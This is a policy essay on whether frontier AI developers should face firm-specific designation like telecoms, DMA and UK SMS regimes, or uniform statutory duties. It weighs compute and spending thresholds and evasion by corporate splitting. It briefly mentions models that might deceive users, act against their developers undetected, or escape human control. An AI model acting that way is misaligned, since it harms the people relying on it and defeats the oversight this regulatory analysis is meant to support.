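# Designating Frontier AI Developers for Firm-Specific Regulation: Lessons from Telecoms and Digital Markets

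## How designation regimes work

In a designation regime, a public authority formally names a firm, or one of its services, and the firm then has legal duties that others in its industry do not. Telecoms regulators have used designation for decades on the operators of dominant networks. The European Union adopted a version for large digital platforms in 2022, and the United Kingdom followed in 2024. In US finance, regulators can designate a non-bank firm as a systemically important financial institution (SIFI) if its distress could threaten financial stability. It is an open question whether designation would also suit the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

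Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers, though laws define the term differently, often by the amount of computation used to train a model. Safety oversight of these companies concentrates on a few severe risks. A model might give someone the expert help they need to make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out cyberattacks on a scale that human hackers could not manage. It might also act against its developer's intentions in ways the developer fails to notice or cannot stop. These harms could affect very large numbers of people, most of them not the company's customers, and some would be irreversible.

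Legislators built the designation regimes for telecoms and digital platforms to restrain market power, which is roughly a firm's ability to set terms that customers and rivals have little choice but to accept.

In telecoms, regulators designate firms as having significant market power (SMP). Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, does so under the *Communications Act 2003*, and national regulators in the EU do so under *Directive (EU) 2018/1972*, the European Electronic Communications Code. The central tests are worded almost identically because UK telecoms law developed under EU law. The European Commission has proposed replacing the Code with a Digital Networks Act. For digital platforms, the Commission designates "gatekeepers" under the EU's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA. Since January 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has had a similar power to designate firms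 as having strategic market status (SMS) under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*.

All of these regimes designate a firm in relation to something specific: a market in telecoms, a "core platform service" under the DMA, or a "digital activity" in the UK. A company can therefore have special duties for its search engine but none for its word processor.

### Why legislators went beyond competition law

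Competition law already forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position. To enforce it, an authority waits for conduct that looks abusive, defines the market, proves dominance and abuse, and then defends its decision on appeal. If the same firm goes on to do something slightly different, the authority has to repeat much of that work. In the DMA's recitals, which set out the reasons for the regulation, EU legislators objected that this enforcement comes after the event and requires a long investigation of complicated facts in every case. They also objected that it misses powerful firms that are not legally dominant.

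In telecoms the same judgement is part of the legal test, because Ofcom may single out a market for SMP regulation only if it considers competition law alone insufficient to address the problems there. Prevention and speed both mattered in the UK debate on platforms. *DMCC Act the new digital markets competition regime for SMS firms*, by lawyers at Bristows, notes that the CMA can use its new requirements to prevent future problems as well as to remedy existing ones. It also describes appeals as one of the main points of dispute while the Bill was in Parliament, where the need for proper legal review of the CMA's decisions was set against the need for prompt action.

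Designation moves most of the hard economic argument to the start. The regulator makes the case once for a firm and a service, and the duties then apply without anyone having to prove a new abuse each time. Ordinary competition law continues to apply alongside these duties.

### What triggers a designation

Telecoms regulators start with a market and consider individual firms later. Ofcom first identifies the market, by area and locality among other things. It then checks whether the market meets all three of these criteria: barriers to entry are high and lasting, the market's structure does not tend towards effective competition within a period that Ofcom sets, and competition law alone is insufficient. EU regulators apply the same criteria, but if the Commission has put a market on its recommended list, they treat the criteria as met unless they find that national circumstances differ.

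The regulator then decides which firms, if any, have significant market power (SMP). A firm has SMP if its position is equivalent to dominance, which the European Union defines as enough economic strength to behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Two or more operators can hold that position jointly. In the UK, an operator can also qualify partly because of its strength in a closely related market, if the links between the two markets let it use its power in one to strengthen its position in the other.

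Regulators have to look ahead when they make these assessments, and under the Code they have to imagine the market without the SMP rules. Otherwise, a successful price cap would make prices look competitive, and the regulator would remove the cap. The CMA must similarly look at least five years ahead and take account of what it would expect to happen if it did not designate the firm. A safety regulator would also need to consider how a company would behave without supervision, since a clean record under supervision is weak evidence of that.

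The DMA begins with numbers. The Commission must designate a firm that meets three requirements, and for each of them EU legislators wrote a numerical stand-in that creates a presumption:

- The firm has a significant impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission presumes this if the firm had at least €7.5 billion of EU turnover in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and provides the same core platform service in at least three member states.
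- Its service is an important gateway through which businesses reach consumers. Here the figures are 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- It has an entrenched and durable position, or foreseeably will have one soon. The Commission presumes an entrenched position if the firm met the user figures in each of the last three financial years.

A firm can fall under the regime only if it provides a core platform service. The ten listed kinds include search engines, social networks, operating systems, browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants. AI models themselves are not listed, but the definition of a virtual assistant (software that handles tasks or questions and gives access to other services) looks broad enough to cover some products built on them.

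A firm that crosses all the thresholds must report itself to the Commission within two months. It can argue that it is an exception, but the Commission can dismiss arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. The Commission must also designate a firm that misses some of the thresholds if a market investigation finds that it meets the three underlying requirements. The factors the Commission considers include network effects, data advantages, how hard it is for users to switch, and how the firm's businesses are connected.

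The UK test uses a size figure too, but only as a filter. The CMA may not designate a firm unless its group has global turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion. Passing that filter proves nothing in itself. The CMA must go on to find that the firm has "substantial and entrenched market power" in a digital activity with a link to the UK, and also a "position of strategic significance" in it. Any one of four facts will establish strategic significance:

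- the firm has reached a significant size or scale in the activity;
- a significant number of other businesses depend on the activity in their own work;
- the position would let the firm extend its power into a range of other activities;
- the position lets the firm determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave.

Even then, the CMA may decide not to designate the firm, whereas the Commission must designate any firm that meets the DMA's requirements. The CMA therefore has much more room to choose which firms to designate, and firms have more reason to lobby it.

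### From investigation to decision

Before making a telecoms finding, Ofcom publishes its proposal and reasons, normally allows at least 30 days for responses, and considers them. In exceptional and urgent cases it can skip this consultation, but the finding is then temporary.

Under the DMA, the Commission has 45 working days to designate a firm that meets every threshold. If the firm has raised a serious argument against the presumptions, the Commission can open an investigation, which it should try to finish in five months. The target for investigating a firm below the thresholds is twelve months. A firm gains little by withholding facts, because the Commission can designate an uncooperative firm on the information it has and can fine it up to 1% of worldwide turnover for missing or misleading information. The DMA also prohibits firms from splitting a service to stay under the thresholds.

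The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a strategic market status (SMS) investigation once it has reasonable grounds to think that it may be able to designate a firm. It must consult the public on its proposed decision and decide within nine months, though it can extend the period in some circumstances. For example, the CMA published its *Proposed decision* (2026) on Microsoft for comment on 16 October 2026. The proposed designation concerns Microsoft's "business software ecosystem". A digital activity can be this wide because the CMA may treat several activities of one firm as a single activity if they have similar purposes or work in combination.

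Designation regimes differ in what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. In the UK, if the CMA misses the deadline in a first investigation, the law treats it as having decided not to designate the firm. If it misses the deadline when reconsidering an existing designation, the designation lapses. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper's obligations continue while the Commission reviews its status. For a regulator with few staff and a well-resourced opponent, such a default could matter as much as the legal test for designation.

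### The duties

Telecoms regulators choose a designated operator's duties from a list in the Code. They can require the operator to publish its prices and technical terms, treat other providers as it treats its own retail arm, keep separate accounts for its wholesale business, let rivals use its ducts, poles and masts, and give them access to parts of its network. They can also control its prices. The regulator must base each obligation on the problem its market analysis found and choose the least intrusive way of dealing with it. It can impose an access remedy that is not on the list only if it shows exceptional circumstances and gets the Commission's authorisation. In the UK, once Ofcom finds that a provider has significant market power (SMP), section 87 requires it to set whichever of the authorised *SMP services conditions* it considers appropriate for that provider.

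The DMA itself sets out gatekeepers' duties, and a gatekeeper has six months to comply with them after the Commission lists a service in the designation decision. Some duties are prohibitions that apply more or less as written. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine a person's data across its services without consent, or stop businesses from selling more cheaply elsewhere. Others leave more to work out. A gatekeeper must let users uninstall apps, must not rank its own products above those of rivals, and must not use the private data of businesses on its platform to compete with them. Gatekeepers' messaging services must also interoperate with rival services on request, starting with one-to-one text messages and extending to groups after two years and to voice and video calls after four.

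The Commission can specify what a particular gatekeeper must do to meet the duties in that more open-ended group and those on messaging. It opens proceedings, sends the firm its preliminary findings within three months, publishes a summary so that outsiders can comment, and decides within six months. The measures must be proportionate in that gatekeeper's circumstances. A gatekeeper can also ask the Commission to look at its plans, but the Commission can decline.

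In the UK, a designated firm has no conduct duties until the CMA imposes them. The CMA's main instrument is the conduct requirement, a rule about how the firm must behave in the designated activity. Bristows call the resulting duties "bespoke", though the CMA's discretion is limited. Each requirement must be a proportionate way to serve one of three objectives in the 2024 Act: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It must also belong to one of 13 permitted types, which the Secretary of State can amend by regulations. Five types impose positive obligations, such as trading on fair and reasonable terms or giving users notice of important changes, and the other eight prohibit conduct such as favouring the firm's own products, restricting interoperability or using data unfairly. The CMA must consult before it imposes a requirement and publish its reasons, but it can run that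 consultation at the same time as the one on designation, so the first duties can follow soon after designation.

Pro-competition interventions go further. The CMA can make one when it finds that a feature of the activity prevents, restricts or distorts competition, even if the firm has broken no rule. The investigation can take up to nine months, and the CMA then has another four months to make the intervention, or six if there are special reasons. The intervention can be a recommendation to another public body or an order against the firm, and the order can cover more than the designated activity. The CMA can also impose a requirement on a trial basis and have the firm treat different groups of users differently, to find out what works before it settles on a remedy. Regulators seldom have an explicit power to run such experiments, and it would be an attractive one to copy for frontier AI,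 where nobody yet knows which safety duties do much good.

### Monitoring and enforcement

Regulators need to know whether designated firms are meeting their duties. A DMA gatekeeper must report in detail on its compliance within six months of designation, publish a summary, and update both at least once a year. It must also run a compliance function that is independent of its operations, under a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body. The Commission can demand data, algorithms and information about testing, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. The CMA can require a firm to produce information that does not yet exist, including by performing a demonstration or test, and to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. It can also appoint an expert to report on the firm and make the firm pay for the work. Under both digital regimes, designated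 firms must also report certain mergers. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about every digital acquisition before it takes effect. SMS firms must report deals worth £25 million or more to the CMA if the target has a UK connection and the firm's stake crosses certain levels, and must then wait before completing them.

If the CMA suspects a breach of a conduct requirement, it has six months to investigate. It must drop the case if the firm persuades it that the conduct brings users benefits that outweigh the harm to competition and that they could not get without it. The DMA has no such defence. The Commission can exempt a gatekeeper from a duty only on grounds of public health or public security, and can suspend a duty only if, in exceptional circumstances, complying would endanger the viability of the firm's EU business. The Commission aims to decide within twelve months of opening proceedings.

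Both regulators can issue interim orders in urgent cases. Both can also accept commitments, which are promises from a firm that become binding once the regulator accepts them. The CMA can accept commitments in any conduct investigation and in place of a pro-competition order, whereas the DMA allows them only in the procedure for repeat offenders. The CMA alone can settle a payment dispute by having the firm and its trading partner each submit a price and choosing one of the two. It can do this if the firm has already broken an order to trade on fair terms and nothing else would fix the problem in reasonable time.

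The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the CMA has the same ceiling under the SMS regime in the 2024 Act. Both can add daily penalties of up to 5% of daily turnover. But the Commission's ceiling rises to 20% if a gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar infringement for the same service within eight years. Three infringement decisions within eight years amount to "systematic non-compliance". If the firm has also kept or extended its gatekeeper position, the Commission can impose structural remedies, such as the sale of a business, or temporarily ban it from acquisitions in the affected services. In telecoms, Ofcom can fine a provider up to 10% of the turnover of its relevant business, a narrower base than worldwide group turnover. The Code leaves the level of fines to member states.

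### Review and removal

An SMS designation lasts five years. The CMA can review it at any time, and must start a review at least nine months before it expires to decide whether to designate the firm again or let the designation end. Conduct requirements normally end with the designation, but the CMA can keep some in force temporarily to protect people who had come to rely on them.

Telecoms regulators must repeat the market analysis within five years, or six in exceptional cases. If Ofcom finds that an operator no longer has SMP, it must revoke every condition based on the earlier finding. Regulators under the Code must also withdraw obligations from a market that no longer justifies them, after a notice period for those who depend on them. Ofcom cannot modify an SMP condition unless it has analysed the market again or is satisfied that the market has not materially changed. The CMA, by contrast,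 can vary a conduct requirement without reopening the designation.

A DMA designation has no expiry date. The Commission must check at least every three years that each gatekeeper still meets the requirements, and at least every year whether new firms do. It can amend or repeal a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or if the designation was based on wrong information.

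| | Telecoms SMP | DMA gatekeeper | UK SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Ofcom; national regulators in the EU | European Commission | CMA |
| Legal test | Position equivalent to dominance in a defined market | Significant impact, important gateway, entrenched and durable position | Substantial and entrenched market power, plus strategic significance |
| Size figures | None | Create a presumption: €7.5bn EU turnover or €75bn market value, with 45m end users and 10,000 business users | Act as a filter: over £25bn global or £1bn UK turnover |
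| Time to decide | At least 30 days' consultation in ordinary UK cases | 45 working days above all thresholds; 12-month target below them | 9 months, extendable |
| Source of duties | Regulator picks from a menu | Common list in the regulation | CMA writes them, within 13 types |
| Maximum fine | UK: 10% of relevant turnover | 10% of worldwide turnover; 20% for repeats | 10% of worldwide turnover |
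| Duration | Review within 5 years, exceptionally 6 | No expiry; review at least every 3 years | 5 years, renewable |

### Coverage and content

Designation involves two choices, though people often talk about it as one, and proposals for AI get muddled when they don't distinguish them. The first is whether the law applies to firms that a regulator has named or to every firm above some threshold. The second is whether each firm gets duties written for it or all of them get the same duties.

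The DMA and the SMS regime both apply to named firms, but they differ in how they set those firms' duties. The Commission holds its gatekeepers to largely the same list of duties, while the CMA can give two SMS firms quite different ones. Telecoms regulators resemble the CMA because they fit remedies to the problem they found in one operator's market.

The DMA's obligations vary somewhat between firms. The messaging rules don't affect a gatekeeper without a messaging service, and the Commission can specify measures for a single firm. If it designates a firm that is still on its way to an entrenched position, it can apply only the obligations needed to stop the firm from getting there unfairly. For a firm over every threshold, designation mostly confirms what the thresholds already determine, so in practice the DMA is close to a law that binds every firm above a certain size.

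Whom a law covers and whether its duties vary by firm are separate choices. A legislature could name a handful of frontier developers and hold them all to the same safety duties. It could instead cover every developer whose models pass a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation) and have each one write its own safety framework, a plan for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. The duties would then differ from firm to firm without a regulator designating anyone. The complaint that compute thresholds go out of date therefore concerns coverage and doesn't show that duties should vary by company. Similarly, doubts about whether officials understand the technology well enough to write good rules for each company don't settle whom the law should cover.

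Tailoring in the existing regimes also has limits. Ofcom and the CMA both choose remedies from lists set by legislators, who could draw on a long record of competition cases to identify harmful conduct by dominant firms. Legislators who wanted tailored safety duties for AI developers would have to draw up a comparable list with much less experience, or give the regulator more discretion than Ofcom or the CMA has now.

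## The case for designating frontier AI developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers based on characteristics of the companies themselves, such as their spending on AI research. Dean Ball is a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

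This entity-based approach differs from model-based and use-based regulation. Under model-based regulation, duties depend on a property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. Under use-based regulation, duties depend on what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans.

The UK regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie quotes the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who describes AI systems as "regulated at the point of use" by regulators who understand their sectors. Ritchie thinks this works for some problems but also wants safety requirements for the most powerful models.

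Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating how AI is used is not enough to address frontier risks. A bank can check whether a chatbot's loan decisions are fair, but it has little chance of detecting that the model learned during training to deceive people, and the bank itself might be deceived.

They also think use-based laws burden far more people. Their example is Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have had to assess its use of a social media site because the site's algorithm chose who saw a job advert. Better drafting could fix that problem, but it would not help the bank find a hidden flaw in a model.

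### Training compute as a measure of danger

Ball and Ramakrishnan examine model-based regulation through California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and legislators later added the condition that this computation cost at least $100 million. Supporters chose the 10²⁶ figure as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research showed that models become dangerous at that level.

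In the same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan believe o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. The true figure isn't public, so they rely on research released by Microsoft that suggests a size of about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

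Reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and ability because they also use a lot of computation when they answer, and the same model does better on many tasks when it uses more. A threshold based on training compute alone can therefore miss a small model with dangerous skills. It can also cover too many models, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

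Defenders of compute thresholds can answer some of these objections. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend them only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A regulator could then release the harmless ones from further duties. But it is much less likely to catch models that the filter wrongly leaves out, since nobody reviews them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of UK policy, suggests among other options a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the highest-compute model at the time. This would keep the threshold up to date, but o1-mini's successors could still fall below it.

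Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several cases that a law would have to settle:

- A developer uses one model to write practice material for another. Should the computation spent on writing it count?
- A training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Does the repeated work count twice? Does an experimental technique count if it leaves the model no better?
- A model goes on learning after its release. If everything it computes from then on counts as training, the threshold will say very little about how capable it is.
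- A model above the threshold helps to discover a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Should the new model have the same legal status as the old one?

They accept that legislators could answer these questions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers some answers. It recommends counting both repeated computation and abandoned branches of development, so that developers can't hide large parts of their work. Earlier guidance had recommended leaving those out. If two US states chose different answers, the law could cover the same model in only one of them.

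Another option is to regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. This rule would also give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

### Risks that come from the company

The second part of the argument would matter even with a perfect measure of a model's abilities, because some of the risks don't come from any one model.

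Rules about the properties of models would not deal with some failures by the companies that develop them. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. An employee the company failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. Managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures.

Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. Dozens of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large one. If a company uses a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the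 staff and other systems working with it.

They compare drug companies with banks. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes the drug more dangerous, so regulators can concentrate on approving the product. A bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight by managing it badly. AI developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their models and safeguards after release, and people keep finding new ways to attack them.

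Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. If a law required a safety report with each new model, a developer could make twenty small changes and claim that none of them produced one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest instead requiring a report at regular intervals on whatever new capabilities the company has found, plus an extra one before any decision likely to add substantial risk.

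This table applies the three kinds of trigger to some specific cases.

| Case | Company spends over $1bn a year on AI research | Model took over 10²⁶ operations to train | AI has a high-stakes use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer releases a small model with strong hacking skills | Law applies | Law does not apply | Applies to some customers, depending on what they do |
| Spies steal that developer's training methods | Law applies | Law does not apply | Law does not apply |
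| The developer uses its largest model for its own research and never releases it | Law applies | Applies to the model, but perhaps not to the systems around it | Applies only if the law lists this use |
| A company spending $400m a year builds a dangerous model | Law does not apply | Applies if the model passes the line | Applies once someone puts it to a listed use |
| A lender uses a chatbot to assess loan applications | Does not apply to the lender | Does not apply to the lender | Law applies |

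Legislators could also combine a model-based trigger with company-wide duties, so that any developer that has trained one sufficiently large model has to manage the risks of everything it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step. The duties would cover o1-mini if its developer had also trained a larger model above the threshold.

But the duties also have to apply to the whole company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large developers to write and follow a safety framework for each of their "frontier models", which the bill defines by compute. A small but capable model could therefore fall outside the framework even when the bill covers its developer. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee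 this Summer*).

### A threshold of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier. They expect the group's membership and spending to change much more slowly than the models do. Legislators without machine learning expertise should also find it easier to follow a company's spending than the latest training methods. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on the companies that matter most.

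Their sample text covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Research is covered if its aim or foreseeable result is a broadly capable model whose reasoning roughly matches or exceeds a typical person's. They offer the figure and wording only as an illustration. Three invented companies show how the definition would work.

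Ashgrove spends $3.4 billion on AI in 2027. About $800 million of this pays for running models for customers, which probably isn't covered research, but the other $2.6 billion is spent developing new ones. The law applies to Ashgrove and therefore to its small and unreleased models. If Ashgrove cuts its research budget to $900 million in 2028, the law still applies that year because of what it spent in 2027. It can leave the law's coverage in 2029 if it kept to that budget and has no plans to go back above $1 billion.

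Birchfield spends $400 million a year adapting models that other companies have published. The law doesn't cover it, even if one of its models gives better advice on making a pathogen than anything Ashgrove sells. If Birchfield then raises money and adopts a research budget of $1.2 billion for 2028, the law applies from the start of that year, before the company has spent the money. But if it budgets $950 million and spends $1.3 billion, it could argue that the law doesn't apply until 2029.

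Calderstone spends $1.8 billion on research through three subsidiaries, each of which spends $600 million. The parent company itself spends nothing on research. Read literally, the sample text doesn't apply to any of them, because it has no rule for adding their spending together.

A spending threshold is also hard to define. If a company buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for five years, partly for training and partly for serving customers, it is unclear how much it spent on research in any one year. It might also receive computing time from an investor in exchange for shares. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by counting development spending regardless of how the company accounts for it. These questions matter less for Ashgrove, which would be well over the threshold on almost any method of counting. A compute threshold can raise the same difficulty again for each new model.

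Revenue would be easier to measure but a worse guide, because a developer can spend billions before it has much to sell. Roll Call reported that a June 2026 draft of the US bill defined large developers by revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The July version relies mainly on a development spending threshold of at least $1 billion over 36 months, but still requires more than $50 million in revenue over the same period. A well-funded developer with no product could therefore avoid the duties for large developers.

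### Evasion

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try what Calderstone did, but say the law already has ways to deal with it. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners (piercing the veil). Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies. Labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and banking regulators consider who controls whom. They add that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

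A regulator can see what a company is doing and still lack the power to stop it. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a case on piercing the corporate veil, the owner of a New York taxi fleet had divided it among ten small companies. The court held that this division alone did not make the owner personally liable. A regulator that had to persuade a court to pierce the veil before it could supervise Calderstone might wait years.

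Banking's approach is more promising because the law defines control in advance. The FRONTIER Act similarly measures a developer's spending "together with its affiliates", which is meant to ensure that Calderstone's $1.8 billion is counted as one total. But its current wording defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", which leaves some doubt about whether a subsidiary that its parent owns directly would count. That would be easy to correct.

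A partnership between independent companies would be harder to deal with. A cloud provider that doesn't control Calderstone could train a model at its own expense and then license it to Calderstone, and no test of common control would combine their spending. In warning about compute thresholds, Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, point out that many people break large payments into smaller ones because US institutions have to report transactions above $10,000. Companies could split their spending in the same way.

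The largest developers would find it difficult to avoid designation this way. To get below $1 billion, Ashgrove would have to move more than $1.6 billion of research to companies it doesn't control, and so lose some control over its most valuable work. Evasion is a more realistic worry for a company that spends $1.1 billion. The reply to the evasion objection is therefore fairly convincing, as long as the law specifies how to combine related companies.

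### Dangerous models from smaller companies

Birchfield raises a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the biggest developers won't be enough. They say they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else. But they think oversight of the leaders would be necessary, because some risks would be new or greater at the frontier and governments would need to understand them.

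In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) consider thresholds based on general features of developers undesirable for now. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build a very influential model. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry might qualify even though it is only trying out AI. These last two criticisms apply to headcount and total revenue. A threshold based on AI research spending mostly avoids them, but not the problem that DeepSeek illustrates. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also prefers compute thresholds for now, if legislators combine them with other measures.

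Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many more companies may be able to produce frontier models if progress comes to depend less on ever larger initial training runs. Spending would then become a worse guide to danger, much as training compute did.

A law could set a lower spending threshold and combine it with a compute threshold. Birchfield spends $1.2 billion over three years, so the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large developer if it also met the bill's compute and revenue thresholds. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds as budgets grew, but they could not lower them if someone discovered a cheap way to build something dangerous.

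Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is automatic, so no official designates the companies it covers. Legislators could instead combine a spending figure with a power to designate other companies after an investigation, as the DMA does with its thresholds. The European Commission can already designate an AI model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. With the same power over companies, a regulator could designate Birchfield after tests showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen.

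For this to work, the regulator would need evidence about companies it doesn't yet supervise. Independent tests of released models could supply some of it, but companies would still have a reason not to investigate their unreleased models too closely, the same problem Ball and Ramakrishnan found with triggers based on dangerous abilities. Designating companies one at a time is also practical only while there are few, and a regulator would need a different approach if hundreds could build such a model.

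### Why duties might differ between companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately take no position on what the duties should be. They describe a range of possibilities, from publishing information about risky activities to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants receive, and say they may disagree with each other about the details. Ball has separately proposed a system of private governance. Their joint paper addresses only who should be covered, so firm-specific duties need a further argument.

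The case for designating developers individually begins with how much they differ. Bommasani and colleagues describe large differences in their resources, the kinds of models they build and how they release them. Suppose a regulator wants to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor requests, block a user and repair a faulty safeguard the same day. If another company publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't do any of that for copies people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters much more. A third company may keep its best model for internal research, where the main dangers are theft and the model's own unsupervised actions. Neither a duty to monitor customers nor a duty to test before release would address those dangers.

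Security needs also vary between companies. A company that publishes its model weights has little reason to protect them from theft afterwards, though it may still need to protect its training methods. Safety frameworks may also differ in quality, and a regulator could require one company to fix a weak part of its framework without making the others rewrite theirs.

A general principle could bind everyone and still leave room for these differences. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, with specific rules about how to test them. But if the law contains only a principle, someone eventually has to decide whether each company did enough. That decision is specific to the company, and it may come only after something has gone wrong. With a firm-specific duty, the company could know in advance what it has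 to do.

The other reason for tailoring is that a regulator could try a requirement on one company before imposing it on the rest. Toner and Fist suggested that developers should first report what assessments they carry out, and that regulators should turn these into requirements over time. With firm-specific duties, a regulator could go further by requiring one developer to let outside experts test a model during training, then seeing whether the tests found anything useful before deciding whether to require the same of others. The CMA's power to run trials is a precedent for this.

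Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* comes closest to making this argument for AI safety. It draws on bank supervision, in which officials can see a company's internal documents, question its staff and use their judgement about when to intervene. Wills proposes that legislators prohibit certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. At first, supervisors would mainly collect information and spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release or require changes to a system.

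Bennett builds on this in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, arguing for a permanent team for each developer. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett thinks the same model is affordable for AI because only three to six US companies are at the frontier. Similar teams for six developers would need 90 to 120 people. Each team would learn how its company worked, and reviews of one issue across several companies would help the teams compare them.

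Few authors seem to have made the full argument for designating AI developers, and fewer still have drawn on telecoms or the UK's strategic market status regime. Wills and Bennett discuss neither. Bommasani and colleagues cite the designation of US banks and large EU platforms as examples of how to set a threshold, and Toner and Fist cite the same EU platform rules for a similar purpose. A U.S. Senate bill labels AI companies "systemically important" to tax them. The case for giving AI developers formal, revisable duties like those Ofcom or the CMA can impose therefore rests largely on combining these separate arguments.

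The more frontier AI developers differ, the more they need separate duties, but the less a regulator can learn about one from its experience with another. Some lessons should transfer easily. For example, a good way to check whether an employee could copy a model's weights would probably be useful at any company that keeps its weights secret. But knowing how long a gradual release should last wouldn't help a regulator much with a company that publishes its weights all at once.

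Trying a duty on one company can also affect competition. If the duty delays that company's products by three months, customers may move to a rival that takes less care. A regulator might reasonably begin with light duties, such as giving it access to test results, and impose burdensome ones on all comparable developers at the same time.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if no other approach can achieve their aims, and if those aims matter more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Wills believes that frontier AI meets this condition. Supporters of firm-specific duties similarly need to show that uniform rules would fail in some important way, because uniform rules are more predictable and leave less to officials' judgement. Differences between developers aren't enough on their own to prove that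 uniform rules would fail.

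## The case for uniform duties written into law

Under a uniform law, legislators set a threshold, such as an amount of training compute, and every developer that crosses it has the same duties. No official has to decide on a particular company first. In August 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a detailed federal version in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover any developer that has started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, AI that automates AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape human control. The frameworks could differ, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for all of them.

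### Why treat developers alike

One advantage of uniform duties is that they apply without a designation case, which can take the CMA nine months. Under California's law, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a large enough model, so some duties can apply before the model exists. The company could still dispute whether it had met the threshold, but a court would only have to settle how much computation it used or how much money it made, rather than judge how powerful or dangerous it was.

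Among the companies the law covers, uniform duties also avoid the competition problem that arises when a regulator tests a duty on one company. They leave less to bargain over as well. A company that negotiates its own duties can offer cooperation in return for lighter terms, and each of its rivals will want the same deal. Developers would still lobby over a common standard, but any concession would apply to all of them, and critics would have only one text to watch.

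In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI contrasts rules of this kind with the Trump administration's actions in June 2026, when it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and complains that the government never specified its criteria. The episode is weak evidence against designation as the UK practises it, because the CMA must consult, publish its reasons and defend its decisions on appeal. It better supports the view that a government with no statute to apply may deal with companies one at a time anyway.

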